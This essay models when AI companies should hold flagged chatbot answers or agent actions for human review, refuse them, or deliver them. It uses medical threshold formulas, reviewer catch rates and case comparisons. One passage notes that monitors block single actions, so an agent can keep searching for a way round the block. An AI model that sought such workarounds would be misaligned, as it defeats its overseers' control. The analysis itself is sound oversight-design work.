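| Harm | *H* | *u* | *c*·*u*·*H* | Hold if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
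| Mild | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Moderate | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Severe | 1,000 | 0.9 | 720 | 0.14% |

An *H* of 1,000 can be reasonable even for answers that can kill, because most people who get a dangerous answer don't act on it. Counting only lost time, a death 40 years early is as bad as about 3.5 million six-minute delays. If one dangerous answer in 3,500 led to a death, *H* would average about 1,000.

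Medicine has a similar formula. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that a doctor who can't do any more tests should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is how much treatment helps a sick patient, and the harm is how much it hurts a healthy one. If the "treatment" is a hold, the benefit is *c*·*u*·*H*, the harm is *D*, and the two formulas are the same.

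### Rare harms

Suppose ten out of a million answers are harmful, and the software flags 90% of them and 0.1% of the rest. It then flags nine harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of the flagged answers are harmful.

That is more than six times the threshold for severe harm. Holding all the flagged answers would prevent 9 × 720 = 6,480 units of harm and cause 1,000 delays. If the harm were mild, the same hold would prevent only about seven units. A hold for mild harm would be justified only if the software made no more than seven false positives in a million answers.

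Even severe harm can be too rare to justify a hold. If only one answer in a million were harmful, precision would fall to 0.09%, which is below the 0.14% threshold.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new answers to past ChatGPT conversations and used software to label the results. It estimated that 8.6 in 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy and about 20 in 100,000 would violate its mental health rules. At the detection rates above, about 7% of harassment flags and 15% of mental health flags would be correct.

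A precision of 7% is too low to justify a hold if the harassment is mild. The 15% precision for mental health is far above the threshold for severe harm, but the harmless answers in this category may be going to people in crisis. If delaying one of those answers is more than about 130 times as harmful as an ordinary delay, the hold does more harm than good.

Precision can also vary within a category. At 0.9% precision, a company shouldn't hold every answer flagged for moderate harm. But if the 100 highest-scoring answers included six of the nine harmful ones, precision among those 100 would be 6%, well above the 2.4% threshold. The company could hold them and deliver the other 909, of which about 0.3% would be harmful.

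### When to refuse without a review

If an answer is very likely to be harmful, there may be little point in asking a reviewer. Pauker and Kassirer described a similar choice for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They calculated two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should test only if the probability falls between them, treat without testing if it is higher, and do neither if it is lower.

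For a flagged answer, the three options are to deliver it and review it later, hold it for a person, or let software refuse it. Let *R* be the cost of refusing a harmless answer, and assume that reviewers never reject one. Refusing avoids the harm that reviewers would miss, (1 − *c*)·*H*, but costs harmless users *R* instead of *D*. Refusal is therefore better than a hold when *p* is above

(*R* − *D*) / (*R* − *D* + (1 − *c*)·*H*)

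If a refusal is 20 times as bad as a delay, this threshold is about 9% for severe harm. The company should deliver the answer if *p* is below 0.14%, ask a person between 0.14% and 9%, and refuse above 9%.

When no reviewer is free, the company can either refuse the answer or deliver it for later review. Given the same costs, refusing is better if *p* is above about 2%. At a precision of 0.9%, the company should deliver the answers, even though it would hold them if a reviewer were free. If the harm were ten times as bad, it should refuse them.

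### Uncertain and overstated severity

Companies can only estimate *H*. When it is uncertain, they should use the average of the possible values, not the most likely one.

Suppose a wrong answer about a heart medicine does mild harm 95% of the time and severe harm 5% of the time. The harm that later review can't undo averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 900, or about 46, nearly all of it from the severe cases. The threshold is 2.6%, much closer to the threshold for severe harm than to that for mild harm. Averaging *H* and *u* separately and then multiplying them would put the harm that can't be undone at only 13, because severe harm is also the hardest to undo.

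*H* should include only the harm that withholding the output would prevent, which may be very little if the user would carry out an attack even without it.

Companies also have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss this problem with recurring blood clots, where a new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm that treatment should prevent. For a chatbot, suppose one in 100 answers containing a wrong dose causes an injury, and each injury is as bad as 1,000 delays. *H* is then 10 if *p* is the chance that the answer contains a wrong dose, but 1,000 if *p* is the chance that somebody gets hurt. A company that used the chance of injury with an *H* of 10 would understate the danger a hundredfold.

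#### When software grades severity

Software may also give too many answers a high severity grade. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 openly available language models 10,000 factual questions each. Other models graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case). Two models graded each answer, and a third graded it if the first two disagreed by too much.

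In a pilot, a human expert graded 100 of these answers, which came from three models. The judges gave about five times as many answers as the expert did a grade of 2.5 or higher, the level at which an error would clearly mislead a reader. They caught every answer the expert graded that high, but the expert agreed with only 18% of the grades they gave at this level.

The pilot provides better evidence that the software judges overgrade severity than that they catch every severe error. The published percentages imply that the expert rated only two answers at 2.5 or higher, while the judges rated 11 that high. Judges that miss half of all severe errors would still have a 25% chance of catching both.

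A separate check supports the finding about overgrading. An expert reviewed another 340 answers that the judges had graded 2.0, a moderate error, and thought 33.5% of those grades were clearly too high and 18.5% were debatable. The judges had penalised some correct answers for adding caveats or rounding a number.

Human graders can also disagree. In a larger study, three experts graded 519 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of their average grade was 0.85, but the reliability of a single expert's grade was only 0.66. A company that relies on one person's grade will therefore make some mistakes too.

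Wang's scale measures how wrong an answer is, not how much it would hurt someone. An invented book gets the highest severity grade even if nobody looks for it. An AI model also wrote the questions, and the study didn't cover the leading companies' private models.

Even heavy overgrading does not necessarily change the decision to hold. If only 18% of the harmful answers that a company grades as severe really are severe, and the rest are mild, the threshold rises from 0.14% to about 0.75%. The hold in the million-answer example is then still worthwhile, but only by a small margin.

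### Reviewers who tire

The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of harmful outputs is optimistic. The miss rates from earlier experiments give much higher thresholds for severe harm:

| Reviewer | Share caught | Hold if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 80% | 0.14% |
| Doctors checking drafts with planted errors | About 33% | 0.33% |
| Claude Code testers, whole session | 13.6% | 0.8% |
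| Claude Code testers, after 50 or more requests | About 5% | 2.2% |

At a precision of 0.9%, a hold is worthwhile only if reviewers catch more than about 12% of harmful answers. The testers as a whole catch slightly more than that, but the tired ones catch less.

At a 5% catch rate, a human hold is not the best option for severe harm at any value of *p*. With the refusal cost used earlier, the company should deliver the answer and review it later if *p* is below about 2%, and let software refuse it if *p* is higher.

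A company that lowers its threshold also sends reviewers more harmless answers, which may make them less careful, so it should measure *c* again after the change.

### Choosing cases when reviewers are scarce

The formula treats each flag separately, but every extra hold also delays the cases behind it, so *D* is higher when reviewers are busy. In the million-answer example, the hold stops being worthwhile if *D* is more than about 6.5 times its assumed value, as it easily could be for an answer held overnight.

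Bartolucci and Vivo include this cost in their model of a reviewer who decides which AI drafts to check. The reviewer checks a draft if the chance of an error is above

cost of reviewer's time / (reviewer's skill × cost of a missed error)

A longer queue raises the threshold because it makes the reviewer's time more valuable. If the queue stays the same and a missed error is ten times as harmful, the threshold is a tenth as high. A busy reviewer should therefore start by skipping the drafts in which a missed error would do the least harm.

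The model also predicts that a busy reviewer will spend less time on the drafts they still check. The reviewer stops once the remaining chance of an error falls to the threshold. In the earlier example, checked drafts would have a 33% chance of error after review instead of 11%.

#### Ranking cases by what a review can change

Reviewers also have to decide which cases to read first. The most suspicious answer isn't always the best choice, because a reviewer may not be able to fix it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by this score:

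chance of error × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

The researchers tested it on 720 answers to questions about company finances and scientific claims. They had introduced errors into half of the answers, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. The simulated reviewer could check only 144 answers, or 20%.

| Measure | Ranked by chance of error | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
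| Wrong answers nobody reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left uncorrected | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Uncorrectable or unreviewed harm, weighted by impact | — | — |

The dashes mark a combined figure that Park and colleagues didn't calculate. When only unreviewed errors were counted and weighted by impact, the share rose from 54.9% to 66.8% under their ranking.

Under both rankings, nearly all 144 answers selected for review were wrong. But only about 43 of those chosen by chance of error were correctable, compared with 102 of those chosen by review value. Ranking by review value also left more high-impact errors unreviewed. In one run, the simulated reviewer read almost every answer with a changed number and none that overstated how widely a finding applied.

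These results depend on values the researchers set by hand. For example, they assumed that a changed number is easy to correct but has a third of the impact of a wrong conclusion. When they raised the values behind ease of correction by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. No human reviewers took part, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as correctable.

A company would also need to change the ranking before using it for holds. Park and colleagues give credit only for correcting an answer, but a reviewer who doesn't know the right dose can still prevent harm by withholding an answer that gives a dangerous one. For holds, the ranking should replace "ease of correction" with the chance that the reviewer either corrects the answer or withholds it.

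### Harm that happens before anyone can act

The value of *u* depends on how fast the harm happens and how soon a reviewer gets to the case. Suppose an agent is leaking a company's records at a steady rate over 24 hours, and the full leak would be as bad as 1,000 delays. If a person reviews the flag within an hour, only about 4% of the harm has happened, and the threshold for a hold is a precision of about 3%. If the review takes a day, all of the harm has happened, and the threshold falls to about 0.13%. At a precision of 0.9%, a company whose reviewers take a day should hold the action, while one whose reviewers respond within an hour can let it run.

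*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report how long their staff take to review and fix a problem after software has correctly flagged it. During that time, agents can keep causing harm at machine speed. It also proposes separate reporting for flags that AI agents resolve without a person, since thousands of quick automated decisions could otherwise hide slow human review.

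For a deletion without a backup, *u* is 1, so something has to stop the action before it runs. Stopping one action may not be enough. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that monitors generally block individual actions, so the agent can keep looking for a way round the block. For severe harm, pausing the whole task until a person has reviewed it would be safer.

### How the six cases compare

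| Case | What is held | Who decides | Stated time | Threshold | What can be undone | If no reviewer is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, default mode | Each block of an answer | Software | About 50–100 milliseconds per scan | Medium severity, unless the customer changes it | Text can be removed, but not from the user's memory | No effect on the answer |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: biology and cyberattacks | Some answers | Software | None | High-risk content under each company's rules | Access can be withdrawn, but not knowledge | No effect on the answer |
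| Trusted Contact | The alert | Trained reviewers | Target of under one hour | "Serious safety concern" | A false alert can be explained, but not unsent | The alert waits |
| OpenAI's police reports | The report | OpenAI's staff | None | Imminent and credible risk to others | A ban can be reversed, but not a police visit | The report waits |
| Utah prescriptions, first stage | Every prescription | Doctors | Doctronic: usually under 30 minutes | None: doctors review all of them | Treatment can stop, but some harm may last | The prescription waits |
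| Software agents | Risky actions | The user or software | Set by the developer | Set by the developer | Edits usually, deletions only with a backup | The action is rejected or runs, depending on the settings |

Most of these thresholds are described in words, without the estimates of error rates and costs an outsider would need to check them. Similarly, many medical guidelines classify the risk of a recurring blood clot as high if it exceeds 30% over five years, but Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how such thresholds were calculated.

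#### Filters for chatbot answers

The formula helps explain why chatbot companies use software for holds. If a software check delays a flagged answer by one second instead of six minutes, and the harm from a delay is proportional to its length, the minimum precision that justifies a hold for mild harm falls from 56% to about 0.3%, so a hold is worthwhile even at a precision of 0.9%. The software does more harm when it wrongly refuses a harmless answer than when it delays one.

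Azure departs from the rule by treating mild and severe harm alike, both in its choice of streaming mode and when the filter fails. But Microsoft recommends the default mode for applications that can't remove text later, which fits the rule because *u* is higher for those applications.

In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic act on a low probability of harm because the harm could be severe. This fits the rule, but by the earlier calculation, many of these answers should go to a human reviewer instead of being refused by software. One reason to refuse them anyway is that users can often retry on a less capable model. If retrying is less of a burden than waiting six minutes for a reviewer, refusal is safer than a human hold and also better for harmless users.

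#### Alerts and police reports

For an alert, the "harmful output" is a false alert, and *D* is the danger of delaying a real one. Under the earlier assumptions about Trusted Contact, review is worthwhile only if a false alert is at least 1/2,300 as bad as a death. OpenAI reviews every notice, so it either considers false alerts worse than that or thinks the delay is less dangerous than assumed.

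Human review of reports to the police fits the rule better, because nobody can undo a mistaken police visit. But if an attack seems only hours away, *D* is much higher, and OpenAI should be willing to report with less evidence or after a shorter review.

#### Prescriptions

Utah's rule that doctors approve every early prescription doesn't fit the formula. Assuming a wrong acne cream does mild harm, the formula would justify requiring approval only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. But it leaves out what the company learns about *p* from the early reviews.

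The formula supports a different schedule for each kind of drug. Doctors should keep approving renewals of blood thinners for longer than those of most other drugs, because *u*·*H* is higher.

#### Agents

Letting agents edit files but stopping them before deletions fits the rule closely, because edits and deletions differ mainly in *u*. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to request the user's confirmation for high-risk actions when it operates a computer. Developers can supply their own policy on when it should do so, so a bank could require confirmation for every payment, while a games company could require it for very few actions.

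Asking people to approve every command departs furthest from the rule. If about 1% of requests are for dangerous actions, as OpenAI's figures on Codex suggest, and users catch 13.6% of those, asking every time is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does lasting harm more than about 700 times as bad as an interruption. Deleting a company's only copy of its orders is easily that harmful, but a bad edit that a developer can reverse in a minute is not.
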